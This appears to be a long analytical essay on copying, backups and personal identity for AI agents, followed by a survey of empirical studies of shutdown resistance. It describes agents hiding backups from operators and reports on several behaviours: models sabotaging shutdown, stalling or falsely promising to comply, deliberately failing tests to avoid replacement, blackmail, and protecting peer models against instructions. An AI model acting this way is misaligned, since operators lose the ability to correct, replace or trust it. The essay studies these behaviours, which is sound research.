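An agent that does count the restored program would give up less reward to prevent deletion if it had a backup, but it would also have a reason to interfere with the backup arrangements. At γ = 0.99, raising the chance of a restart after 50 steps from 90% to 100% is worth about 6. Two backups that each have a 70% chance of leading to a restart give a 91% chance together if they are independent, but still only 70% if the same fault or decision would affect both. An agent might therefore try to store extra backups where its operators would not find them.

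A backup also lets operators test the agent, for example by starting a copy and telling it that they are about to delete it. *The Artificial Self* argues that AIs face different strategic considerations from humans, even with the same goals, because people can copy, edit and simulate an AI without its knowledge. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any one of nine test copies, and resisting saves it only if it is the original. It would then give up at most a tenth as much reward to resist as it would if it were sure it was the original.

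### Is one life worth less when copies are cheap?

Hutter argues that cheap copying would make a software mind's life less valuable, much as cheap machines reduced the value of physical labour. People already take more risks in computer games than in real life because they can start again. Hutter suggests that it may become ethically acceptable to freeze, duplicate, modify or even kill AIs if they are abundant or have backups, and that laws against this may never emerge. The economist Robin Hanson quotes these passages in his Overcoming Bias post *Hutter on Singularity* and agrees that people value life less when it is cheap.

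Having many copies and having a backup affect a reward maximiser differently. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 plans to create 1,000 copies that each earn 1 per step, and learns that someone will delete one of them immediately. If the agent sums their rewards, it loses 10, as it would with only one copy. With Orseau's equal weights it loses 0.01, and if it counts only the best copy it loses nothing. A summing agent also loses nothing if the copies share a fixed reward that the remaining 999 will collect. But after the copying, the copy facing deletion loses the full 10 if it counts only its own direct successors. The other 999 copies don't reduce that loss, but a backup of its own might.

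Hutter's argument is therefore most convincing about the value of a life to other people, who can easily replace the program. It applies to the agent's own attitude only if the agent has a backup and takes it into account, or if it values the group in a way that makes one member dispensable.

Shulman describes minds of the second kind. A whole brain emulation is software that behaves like a particular human brain. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and argues that such groups would have large economic advantages.

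For example, an operator could save an emulation when it was rested and at its most productive. For each short task, the operator would start a fresh copy from that state and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase productivity severalfold. The operator could also train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the most successful and delete the rest. Deleting copies after a limited time would prevent their values from drifting apart, so the group could trust its members without watching each one.

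Self-concerned emulations would try to escape this arrangement. Some emulations might accept it because they regarded another copy's survival as their own, and others because they cared more about a cause than about surviving. Shulman compares those committed to a cause to a soldier willing to die for her country, who might do so many times over if other copies could take up her life projects.

Competition would then favour superorganisms over self-concerned workers. If anyone can copy emulations, their wages should fall until they barely cover the hardware's rent. Suppose that self-concerned workers produce 1 per step and superorganisms 1.5. Once superorganisms have bid the rent up to 1.2, self-concerned workers can no longer afford to run. Shulman's 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extends the argument to intelligent software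 in general.

In *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replies that sharing values has drawbacks and that coordination doesn't require it. Copies will diverge as they adapt to different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. A group that kept returning to one saved version would therefore innovate less. Hanson also doubts that values are easy to separate from the rest of a large mind. This doubt seems more relevant to trained systems than to an agent like AIXI, whose definition specifies exactly what it maximises.

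Hanson expects contracts and property rights could provide most of the same gains. An emulation could agree before copying itself that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. A reward maximiser might well sign such a contract and then have a reason to break it. Suppose a machine earns 1.5 per step if a fresh copy replaces the worker at every step, and 1 per step if the same worker stays. At γ = 0.9, an agent that sums the rewards of all the copies would value replacement at 15 and keeping one worker at 10. But a copy that counts only its own direct successors would gain 9 by staying after its first step, so someone would have to enforce the contract against it.

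## Is a copy the same agent?

An original and its copy start with the same code and memories, but each may then care only about its own future. If somebody deletes the original and keeps the copy, whether the original loses anything depends on what it counts as survival. Philosophers have long debated the human version of this case, called fission, in which one person divides into two successors with equal claims to be the original.

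### Survival without identity

In the standard case, which comes from the philosopher David Wiggins, surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the people who wake up have the original's character and seem to remember the original's life. Parfit (1971) drew the most influential lesson from this case in *Personal Identity*.

Parfit finds no satisfactory way to describe, in terms of identity, what happens when each half of a person's brain is transplanted into a different body. The original person could survive if one half were successfully transplanted and the other destroyed, so it would be odd if successfully transplanting both amounted to death. Neither successor is a better candidate than the other for being the original. The two successors are not a single person either, since they could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other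 if they met.

Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters in survival, because the original's relation to each successor contains everything people care about when they hope to survive, and a second successor doesn't remove any of it. He compares regarding division as death to regarding a drug that doubles your years of life as death, the only difference being that in division the extra years run at the same time as the others.

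Parfit argues that what matters is mostly psychological connectedness, meaning direct links such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, or an intention and the act that carries it out. Psychological continuity requires only an overlapping chain of such links, so a person may remember little of what they did forty years ago and still be continuous with that earlier self. Connectedness therefore comes in degrees, unlike identity, which is all or nothing.

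Suppose operators offer to copy an agent to a second machine, run both for 100 steps and then delete the original. If the agent cares about what Parfit thinks matters, it can accept, because the copy will have all its memories and intentions. But Parfit's chains of continuity run only forwards in time, so after the copying, neither the original nor the copy is continuous with the other. Nothing will continue from the original's last 100 steps, so it now has a reason to resist deletion, even though it had good reason to agree beforehand.

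Parfit also links connectedness to discounting in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, a reply to the philosopher David Lewis. He describes people who care less about their distant future because fewer of their present hopes, plans and ideals will survive into it, and argues that this can't be irrational if connectedness is what matters. An agent that lost 1% of its remaining connections to its present self at every step could discount by γ = 0.99 for this reason. It would have no such reason to discount time spent in storage, when nothing about it changes. AIXI, which never forgets any of its history and never changes its goal, would have little such reason to discount at all.

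### Two persons all along

Lewis accepted that mental continuity and connectedness matter, but wanted to keep the common-sense view that identity matters too. His solution is that a case of fission involves two persons from the start. They share a body and every thought until the division, much as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. He defends this view against Parfit in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (Lewis, 1983).

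Suppose one of them, C₁, dies soon after the division while the other, C₂, lives for many years. Parfit objects that C₂'s survival is no use to C₁, because the wrong person survives. Lewis replies that before the division C₁ cannot have a desire for the survival of C₁ alone. The two share one stream of thought, and a single thought can't be self-interested on C₁'s behalf and merely kind on C₂'s. The closest they can come to an ordinary wish to survive is a wish about both of them, which has a weak and a strong version:

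- **Weak:** let at least one of us survive.
- **Strong:** let all of us survive.

Copying followed by deletion satisfies the weak desire but not the strong one. Lewis thinks the weak desire is the one that matters. If C₁ had the strong desire, C₂ would have it too, and neither would have it satisfied. But C₂ lives on for years and clearly has what people want from survival. For a reward maximiser, the weak desire is like counting only the best copy's rewards, and the strong one is like counting only the worst copy's.

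Lewis tests this view on a novel by Justin Leiber, in which a clinic records people's minds from time to time and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis treats the recording as the moment of fission, and says that anyone who would be fairly satisfied with this arrangement mainly has the weak desire. The recording is effectively a backup. Lewis's account implies that a backup made on Monday satisfies the wish to survive that the agent had on Monday. If the agent faces deletion on Friday, its thoughts belong to C₁ alone, and C₁ can now want its own survival, which the backup doesn't provide.

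A drawback of this account is that the number of persons present today depends on what happens later. If the operators cancel tomorrow's copying, there was only one agent in the machine today. Parfit compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. Briggs and Nolan argue in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (2015) that if each of the persons who share a body counts separately morally, then someone who will later divide into 1,000 people counts as 1,000 people now, and small benefits to them can outweigh large benefits to everyone else.

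### One body, one person

In an essay reprinted in *Problems of the Self* (1973), Bernard Williams argues that having the same body is always necessary for being the same person. He imagines a man called Charles who wakes up one day with a new character and claims to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English parliament in 1605. Every claim that historians can check turns out to be right, but Williams denies that Charles is therefore Guy Fawkes.

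The main argument against identifying Charles with Guy Fawkes is known as the reduplication argument. Whatever happened to Charles could also happen to a second man, who would then have the same evidence for being Fawkes. They could not both be Fawkes, since they are two people. Williams concludes that matching memories are not enough for identity, even when there is only one claimant. Parfit accepts the case but concludes that each man's relation to Fawkes would be as good as survival.

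The argument may prove too much. *Reading Williams* (1999), a set of course notes from Pomona College, describes the objection that it also applies to bodies, since surgeons could divide a brain and transplant each half. The argument is also harder to apply to software, which may have no single body. *How to Count AIs* points out that one conversation with a language model can move between computer chips in different parts of the world. If each chip is a body, the agent dies every time the conversation moves to another chip. If the whole network is the body, copying the agent within the network leaves it in the same body.

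An agent that followed Williams would turn down the operators' offer because it would regard the copy as somebody else. Even a move to another machine would be as bad as deletion, as it is for Orseau's slot-centred agents. It might accept a backup restored to its own repaired machine. Williams allows in a later paper, *The Self and the Future* (1970), that if doctors stored the information in a man's brain, repaired the brain and put the information back, it would be an exaggeration to insist that he could not have his old memories.

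"The Self and the Future" is best known for telling one story in two ways. In the first version, a machine swaps the information in two people's brains. Afterwards, one body will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. Before the swap, each person chooses, on selfish grounds, which body gets which. It seems wise to choose the money for the other person's body, because that body will have one's own memories.

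In the second version, somebody tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow. Before the torture, you will lose all your memories and receive false ones copied from another living person. None of this seems to be a reason to stop being afraid. Yet it is one half of the exchange in the first version, and Williams can't find a difference that would let us dismiss either reaction. *Williams on the Self and the Future* (Ninan, 2021) summarises the pattern Williams noticed, which is that imagining the case from the outside supports a psychological account of identity, while imagining it from the inside supports a bodily one. A designer who consulted intuition about an agent's survival might therefore get either answer, depending on the wording of the question.

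Parfit, Lewis and Williams disagree about whether an agent should accept the offer. But on all three accounts, if an original is deleted when its copy is already running, the original does not survive through that copy.

### Where self-interest breaks down

Even an agent that cares about all its successors needs to know how much each one counts. Three principles look reasonable:

- If an agent has only one successor, as after a move, that successor's future counts in full.
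- How much a successor's future counts does not depend on whether the agent has another successor elsewhere.
- Division is not a gain in itself, so two futures just like the one the agent would have had are worth no more than that one.

Suppose an agent with a future worth 10 divides into two agents, each with a future worth 10. Both futures count in full under the first two principles, so the total is 20 if the agent adds them up, but the total is still 10 under the third.

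Orseau's equal weights violate the second principle, since a second copy halves the weight of the first. This conflicts with Parfit's argument that a double success cannot be a failure. An agent that adds up the values of its successors' futures violates the third principle instead. It would agree to divide into two agents with futures worth 6 each, because they total 12, even though both successors would be worse off than if it had never divided. Parfit's comparison with the drug doesn't show which approach is better, because he leaves open how much it matters that the extra years run concurrently.

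Lewis's account has a different problem with self-interest. Suppose that before the division the agent must assign a prize to either its left or its right successor. If there are already two persons, and each should do what is best for itself, then one should choose left and the other right. But they share one body and one stream of thought, so they can make only one choice.

An agent cannot always escape a dilemma by dividing. Parfit imagines someone torn between duty and desire who plans to divide, then do their duty as one successor and do as they please as the other. The plan fails because the successor with the duty inherits the same dilemma. Similarly, an agent that plans for one copy to pay the rent for both has to expect that copy to reconsider.

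### Goals that mention the agent and goals that do not

All these problems arise because the agent's goal refers to the agent. Suppose instead that a forestry robot wants there to be as many trees as possible. It can plant 10 a day, and a copy in a better body could plant 12. If the operators can run only one of the two, the robot has a reason to accept being copied and then deleted, because there will be more trees. It can decide this by predicting what the copy will do, without settling whether the copy is the same robot.

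A robot whose goal is "maximise my reward" has to know whose rewards count. After copying, two robots with a goal about trees still want the same thing, but two robots with a goal about "my reward" may not.

The wording of a goal can be misleading. "Maximise the trees planted by me" refers to the agent, so a robot with this goal must decide whether a copy counts as "me" before it can compare planting trees itself with having a copy plant them. "Maximise the reward received in slot 1" doesn't refer to the agent, but an agent in slot 1 would behave selfishly if it had that goal.

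Wei Dai's post *Where Do Selfish Values Come From?* (2011) lists three ways to build a selfish agent, and copying affects them differently:

- The agent's utility can depend on its own perceptions, as AIXI's does. Copying creates two streams of perceptions, so the designer has to say which one counts.
- The utility can depend on the state of the world and include a detailed description of one individual. An exact copy will fit that description too, unless it mentions a place or some other difference.
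- The agent can start by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. It then cares about both copies until they see different things, and after that each cares only about itself.

Lewis faces the same choice when he considers what the shared thought before a fission could be about. It could be a wish that the one person to whom this moment of thinking belongs should survive, which nothing can satisfy because the moment belongs to two persons. Or it could be a wish that some person to whom this moment belongs should survive, which C₂'s long life satisfies. In ordinary life the two wishes amount to the same thing, and "I want to survive" expresses either. Anyone who writes a goal for an agent that can be copied has to choose between them.

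### Can one calculate the answer?

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, proposes replacing the question of identity with a numerical weight. A "mind-state" is a description of everything going on in a brain, or a similar system, at one moment. Each later mind-state b has a weight, w(b|a), that determines how much an agent now in state a should value what happens in b. The value of a's future is the sum of the utilities of all such later states, each multiplied by its weight.

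The weights come from the same idea as AIXI's preference for short programs. Leuenberger assumes that a simple computer running a random program produces the sequence of mind-states. Given that a occurs somewhere in the sequence, b is more likely to occur too if a short program can produce b from a. The weight is roughly 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest such program.

An agent deciding whether to use a teleporter can compare two expected weights. The first is between its mind-states one day before and one day after teleportation. The second is between two mind-states, also two days apart, of an agent that stayed where it was. If the ratio of the first to the second is close to 1, teleportation is an acceptable way to travel, but if it is close to 0, teleportation is equivalent to suicide for an agent with time worth living ahead of it. Leuenberger adds that the test will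 matter for software agents that travel over the internet.

If the shortest program needs three more bits to describe the state after teleportation, the ratio is about 1/8, and a future that would be worth 10 to the agent if it stayed is worth 1.25 if it teleports. For software copied without loss, the later state should be about as easy to derive from the earlier one as if the agent had stayed, so the ratio should be near 1.

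Nobody can yet carry out the test, because no general procedure can find the shortest program, and Leuenberger says that useful approximations would require a new line of research. The formula also fixes the weights only up to a constant factor that depends on the choice of simple computer, so a ratio of 1/8 might reflect only that choice. Leuenberger suggests that researchers could agree on one kind of computer, but such a convention seems a poor basis for deciding whether a procedure is suicide.

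A deeper difficulty is justifying the step from probability to concern. The formula weights other people's mind-states by the same rule as the agent's own, and Leuenberger proposes a similar ratio to determine whether egoism or utilitarianism is more rational. But someone who cares only about one machine's rewards could accept every number in the calculation and still ask why a short program should make them care about another machine.

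### Sameness of content

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, define the identity of an artificial self by its current contents, which are what the system attributes to itself, its memories of its own past, its beliefs about itself, and its goals. Two systems are the same self to the degree that these contents are similar and guide behaviour in similar ways. A stored memory that no longer affects any decision doesn't count, and neither does a shared personality without the memories.

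Under this definition, an agent's history does not by itself affect whether it is the same self. If somebody erased an agent and all its backups, and a stranger later happened to write a program with the same contents, that program would be the same self. Parfit would disagree, because his psychological continuity requires the right causal connection, which distinguishes continuing to exist from being replaced by an exact lookalike.

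The two accounts also differ about an original that already has a copy. Yoshizawa and Kanai hold that the original and the copy are at first the same self with the same interests, so deleting one just after the copying need not frustrate any of those interests. The potential harm grows as the two diverge, because each acquires contents that the other lacks, and is far greater after a year than after one step. Yoshizawa and Kanai allow an exception for an agent committed to continuing its own particular process. They also note that if welfare depends on conscious experience, each running copy may have to count separately.

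Yoshizawa and Kanai propose an experiment that compares an agent whose files somebody has copied with one whose memories a third party has rewritten in different words. If present content is what counts, the two agents should behave alike in matters concerning themselves. However, Yoshizawa and Kanai say that their criterion of identity is a definition. The experiment can therefore show whether the four kinds of content predict behaviour, but not that the copy is the same self.

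Lawyers also need to count agents, so that they can assign responsibility for what agents do. *How to Count AIs* opens with a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection and ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The assistant and its copies might count as one agent or eighteen. The paper distinguishes thin identity, which links each action to a responsible human, from thick identity, which picks out AI agents with stable and coherent goals. The law needs thick identity to deter the agents themselves, because penalising the wrong agent has no deterrent effect.

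The paper proposes a new kind of company, the A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. The company holds money and computing power, and acts only through a secure digital certificate. Its AI managers would have a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, and companies that chose badly would run out of resources. Over time, the surviving companies should each behave like a single agent, however many copies they contain.

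This avoids the question of whether two copies are the same agent, but self-referring goals could still cause problems. Eighteen identical programs that each aim to maximise "my reward" have different goals, because "my" refers to a different program in each case. One of them might break the law for its own gain if it expected to be deleted before the company paid the fine. The fine would deter it only if it also cared about the company or the remaining copies.

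### Does the value function settle the matter?

The designer of an agent can answer this question by specifying which rewards count and with what weights. The agent then has a definite value for every option, including copying followed by deletion. Conitzer makes the underlying point in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that economics and AI research usually take each agent's identity as given, but people who build AI systems have to decide where one agent ends and another begins.

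This seems right about what the agent will do, provided that the value function covers every case. Covering every case is hard, because agents might merge as well as divide. Parfit imagines a student who can split their mind during an exam, work on two calculations at once and then reunite the halves to write out the better answer. A software agent might well want to work this way. With equal weights, each half counts for ½ after the split. If the merged agent inherits both weights, it counts in full again and the agent loses nothing by splitting. If it inherits only one, everything after the merger counts for half. Orseau's framework has no rule for mergers, because no slot can receive two agents.

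Counting everything with a common ancestor as the same agent also fails if agents merge. Parfit describes beings that fuse every autumn and divide every spring. After enough years, everyone alive may be descended from everyone who was alive at some earlier date, so an agent that cared about all its descendants would care about the whole population.

A complete value function does not settle whether deleting an agent does harm, or which copy a court should order to pay for damage. Making an agent indifferent to its own deletion would not show that the deletion is harmless, just as a person's indifference to death does not show that they will survive it. Parfit thinks we can choose whether to call a successor "me" or "one of my future selves", but that it would be absurd to let our attitude to death depend on that choice of words. A designer's choice of weights is more substantial, because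 the weights determine what the agent will give up for each successor.

Many agents have no written value function. Most of the readings of "my reward" that Orseau lists are equivalent as long as nobody copies or moves the agent, so training without either gives no reason to expect one of them over another. To find out which reading an agent follows, somebody would have to offer it choices on which they differ, such as a higher reward for a copy in exchange for its own deletion.

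Asking the agent is less reliable. Yoshizawa and Kanai cite a 2026 study by Hao and Ho, who trained language models to adopt different conceptions of themselves and found that this changed the models' stated choices about modification and replication. A model's answer may therefore depend on how it has learned to describe itself. Yoshizawa and Kanai suggest instead editing the agent's memory so that a commitment belongs to somebody else, without changing the commitment's content, and seeing whether the agent still gives anything up to honour it.

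Rationality probably doesn't require any particular answer either. Parfit argues that the principle of self-interest has no force of its own. He thinks that if someone doesn't care about their distant future, the only good argument that they should give it equal weight is that they should give equal weight to everyone. The same reasoning applies to copies. An agent that cares only about slot 1 may refuse any reward elsewhere, and a copy-centred agent may accept a large one, without either making a mistake about the facts or the arithmetic.

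Consistency still leaves a copy-centred agent with a choice of goals. It has a reason to stop its future copies from competing, but it could do so either by making each copy care about both or by making both care about the copy in slot 1. Its choice would depend on what it cared about before the copying.

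## Do present AI systems resist deletion or copy themselves?

Nobody has written down a value function for a language model, so nobody can calculate how much it would give up to avoid deletion. Researchers instead put models in situations where somebody is about to stop, replace or erase them, and count how often the models interfere. The results are relevant to the theory only to the extent that these models resemble the agents it describes.

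### Do trained models seek reward?

Turner, whose theorems concern agents that maximise reward, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with rewards usually doesn't produce such agents. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

In one of the essay's examples, a trainer presses a button to reward an agent whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the agent later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but doing so would gradually turn it into an agent that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is. If training has made the agent aim at tidiness, it therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, just as Everitt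 and colleagues' realistic agent has a reason to keep its utility function.

Turner argues that when training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. Suppose an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then equally favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects.

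Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly according to the rewards it received, and accepts that AIXI is a reward maximiser. The argument is weaker for a system that chooses actions by predicting their reward. Language models raise another difficulty that Turner had not yet analysed in 2022. Their training text covers reward and reinforcement learning, so a model can produce reasoning about its score from the start, and reward can strengthen that reasoning.

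Gaming a task doesn't show whether a model aims at reward. A coding model might write the expected test results into its program because it aims at the reward, because it aims at passing the tests, or because similar shortcuts worked in training. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues therefore say their benchmark of shortcuts cannot show whether a model represents a reward function at all. Turner's definition suggests a better test, in which the model must choose between getting the reward and completing the task.

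If Turner is right, the instrumental argument for self-preservation still applies, since it doesn't depend on reward. Results that depend on reward, such as AIMU's readiness to die when every reward is negative, would not carry over. The main experiments on shutdown don't test those results, because they use already trained models and don't vary the rewards in training.

### How often do models resist?

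Models rarely resist a plain request to stop in the middle of ordinary work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took 150 recorded sessions of AI agents doing software work and cut each one off at ten points. They tested seven models with six different requests to stop at each point, for a total of 63,000 tests. A model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

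The models failed to comply with requests to end a session in 0.8% of tests based on bug fixes, 3.6% of those based on command-line tasks and 1.4% of those based on conversations with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the command-line tasks. Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never exceeded 1.1%. The requests don't mention erasing the model, so these tests are about interruption more than deletion.

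The signature made a large difference. In a smaller set of tests without it, Fable 5 failed to comply with 23% of requests on the command-line tasks, compared with none when it could check the sender. Qwen failed to comply with 47.5% without the signature. Some of this may be sensible caution, since a model that ignores an unsigned request may be protecting its operator's work from an intruder. When Biyani and colleagues planted unauthorised stop requests in files that the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none.

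Resistance is much more common when the decision concerns the agent's own future. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person leaves such a decision to an agent with software tools. In one, a hospital pharmacy agent has to file a safety report about its own faulty dose checks. The agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse its shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining in 26.4% of 6,944 conversations. In about 18% of all conversations, it did so and the step the person needed never happened. The rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

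These figures cover stalling and arguing as well as open interference. Claude Haiku 5.5's rate was 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which many operators would welcome. Without those cases, its rate would be about 35%. In 35% of all self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the required step but never did.

Resistance also varied with the type of decision. Agents resisted most often, in 69% of conversations, when they had to give up access or computing power. Resistance to shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine types. This order is odd for a reward maximiser. If its rewards are never negative, it loses at least as much future reward from deletion as from losing some access, because deletion removes that access too. The scenarios differ in other ways, so the order doesn't refute the theory, but it doesn't suggest that a single calculation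 of future reward produces all the behaviour.

How strongly a model resists shutdown seems to depend at least as much on the situation as on the model, so a single figure for it would mean very little. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted in 64% of Zhang and colleagues' conversations, took the tempting shortcut in 16.7% of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' runs, and failed to comply in at most 1.1% of Biyani and colleagues' signed tests.

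Models can also favour themselves when they only give advice. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and a candidate replacement that scored slightly better on average, and asked whether to make the replacement. Each model answered once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of the candidate. Its self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which it advised keeping the system in use when playing that system, but replacing it when playing the candidate. Thirteen of the 23 models had a rate above 40%. The lowest was 3.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the highest was 77.7%, for a fast version of Grok 4.

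A high rate shows that the role changes the advice, but a model that argued for whichever side it was on would produce the same reversal. A low rate is also ambiguous. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered under its own name and saw real test results, it accepted replacement by nearly any rival in at least 51% of trials, even when the rival had lower scores. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that its low rate may reflect too much deference.

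More reasoning lowered the bias. The rate fell from 69.8% to 37.9% when gpt-oss-20b was switched from low to high reasoning, and from 85.6% to 41.6% when Qwen3-8B was allowed to reason. One might expect the opposite from Omohundro's argument, because an agent that thinks further ahead should see more clearly what it would lose. But longer reasoning may also help a model recognise a test of self-preservation, and Migliarini and colleagues could not rule this out.

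### Finishing the task, imitating people or valuing survival

The dispute about causes began with an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which a shutdown threatened to interrupt models solving maths problems. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after being told to allow it. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind described a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They ran each version 1,000 times and counted anything but immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to save work first.

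| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models resisted because they had two conflicting instructions and no clear priority between them. Schlatter and colleagues had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance without eliminating it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested those instructions in their setup and confirmed that their own worked better. The two groups' explanations are similar, since Schlatter and colleagues named the 2026 version of their paper after the finding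 that incomplete tasks induce resistance.

It is unsettled whether resisting shutdown to finish a task is evidence for instrumental convergence. One reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post argued that the theory predicts exactly this behaviour, and that an instruction can outweigh a model's reason for resisting without removing it. A reply distinguished a reason that lasts only as long as the task from a general tendency to avoid shutdown that a model carries from one task to the next.

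The results in the table are consistent with a reward maximiser whose rewards end when it submits its answers. Such an agent would lose reward only if it shut down before submitting. An agent that expected rewards from later tasks would have had a reason to resist in the last version. But a model that had learned to follow instructions, and never estimated any future reward, would also have behaved as Gemini did.

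Biyani and colleagues found other signs that unfinished work affects resistance. In all three kinds of session, models resisted least when told that somebody had cancelled the task. In the bug-fixing sessions, resistance rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end, where the models more often mentioned in their explanations that the work was almost finished. In 61% of the failures to comply in the developer conversations, the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine.

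A model might also resist deletion or copy itself for reasons other than completing its task. It might value its own survival, whatever it is working on. Or it might imitate how people, and machines in stories, respond to threats to their existence, because it learned from text about both. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent with tools can do damage even if it is only playing a character with a survival instinct.

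Zhang and colleagues kept the agent's decision the same but changed who or what would be harmed, to separate the effect of the task from the effect of survival. The percentages show how often agents resisted or deliberately did the work badly.

| Decision | The agent bears the cost | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a knowledge test | 24%, when a high score leads to replacement and deletion | 5%, when the score has no such consequence |
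| Label transcripts to train a deception detector | 21%, when it will monitor the agent | 7%, when it will monitor another agent or an employee |
| Uninstall itself and erase its memory | 10%, when only the agent loses anything | 54%, when the memory also holds a clinic's only notes |
| Carry out a cost cut | 51%, when it removes the agent | 64%, when it removes an ordinary tool |

An unfinished task doesn't easily explain the first two comparisons, since the task doesn't require wrong answers. The knowledge test is especially useful because the agent gives up some of its score to avoid deletion, much as an agent in the theory gives up reward. Zhang and colleagues did not vary how much score it had to give up or how soon the deletion would happen, so the result doesn't show how patient the models are.

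In the other two comparisons, concern for other people or for a useful tool produced at least as much resistance as concern for the agent. None of the agents that defended the tool cited their own fate. A high rate of "self-preservation" in a test can therefore include much behaviour that has little to do with the self.

The two kinds of resistance also respond to different changes. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, the share of conversations in which an agent resisted and the required step never happened fell from 24% to 12%. Cases in which the agent cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of conversations, while those in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the cases about the task and left those about the agent's fate unchanged. An agent's stated reason may not be its real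 one, but this pattern would be surprising if stated reasons were unrelated to why agents resisted.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that threatening an agent's existence hardly changed how often it took shortcuts. They gave ten models seven tasks on realistic computer systems, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. Blocking the official procedure raised the number of runs with a shortcut from 4 to 37 out of 210. When the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered the number from 17 to 1. These results may be compatible with the earlier ones, because most of these shortcuts would have saved the work and not the agent. Both sets of results support the central idea of instrumental convergence, that usefulness for a goal drives the behaviour, but only for goals that the models received as instructions.

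None of these comparisons clearly shows whether a model values survival or imitates those who do. People in stories also resist death more than demotion, so a model that imitated them well would do the same. Zhang and colleagues found that the results also depended on how dramatically a scenario described the consequences. This fits imitation, but an agent that valued survival might also take some descriptions more seriously than others. A more direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes stories about threatened machines.

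Some models may not believe the threat is real. In a third of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This share rose to 89% when the instructions had told it to expect and allow a shutdown. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was a test. In their own experiment, however, telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered resistance only from 68% to 60%. Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't account for most of the resistance in their scenarios.

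### What does a model treat as itself?

A language model could treat its stored weights, its present conversation or the character it plays as the thing that has to survive. Migliarini and colleagues tested a related question by telling two versions of Qwen3-30B that the candidate system was the same model as the one in use, with some further training. The self-preservation rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% in the version without extended reasoning and from 33.2% to 16.7% in the version with it. Calling the candidate a competitor raised both rates by about 5 percentage points.

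The larger fall is less convincing because the second version's original rate had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. Ease of switching, rather than identity, could also explain the result. A fine-tuned version of the same system should be easier to install, so a model that took only that into account would also object less.

When the successors had real product names, the models favoured their own developer's next model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27%, even though Claude had the stronger scores. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether this comes from knowledge of product families or from deliberate training. An experiment could isolate the effect of identity by keeping the successor the same and varying only whether the old model's weights, its conversation or neither would survive. Hao and Ho's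 results suggest that the answer may vary with training.

Models also protect systems that are not their successors. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) describes tests in which eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, learned about their past dealings with another AI model that faced shutdown. All eight disobeyed their instructions in at least some tests in order to protect that model. The highest rate was 99%. The computer scientist Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the other model.

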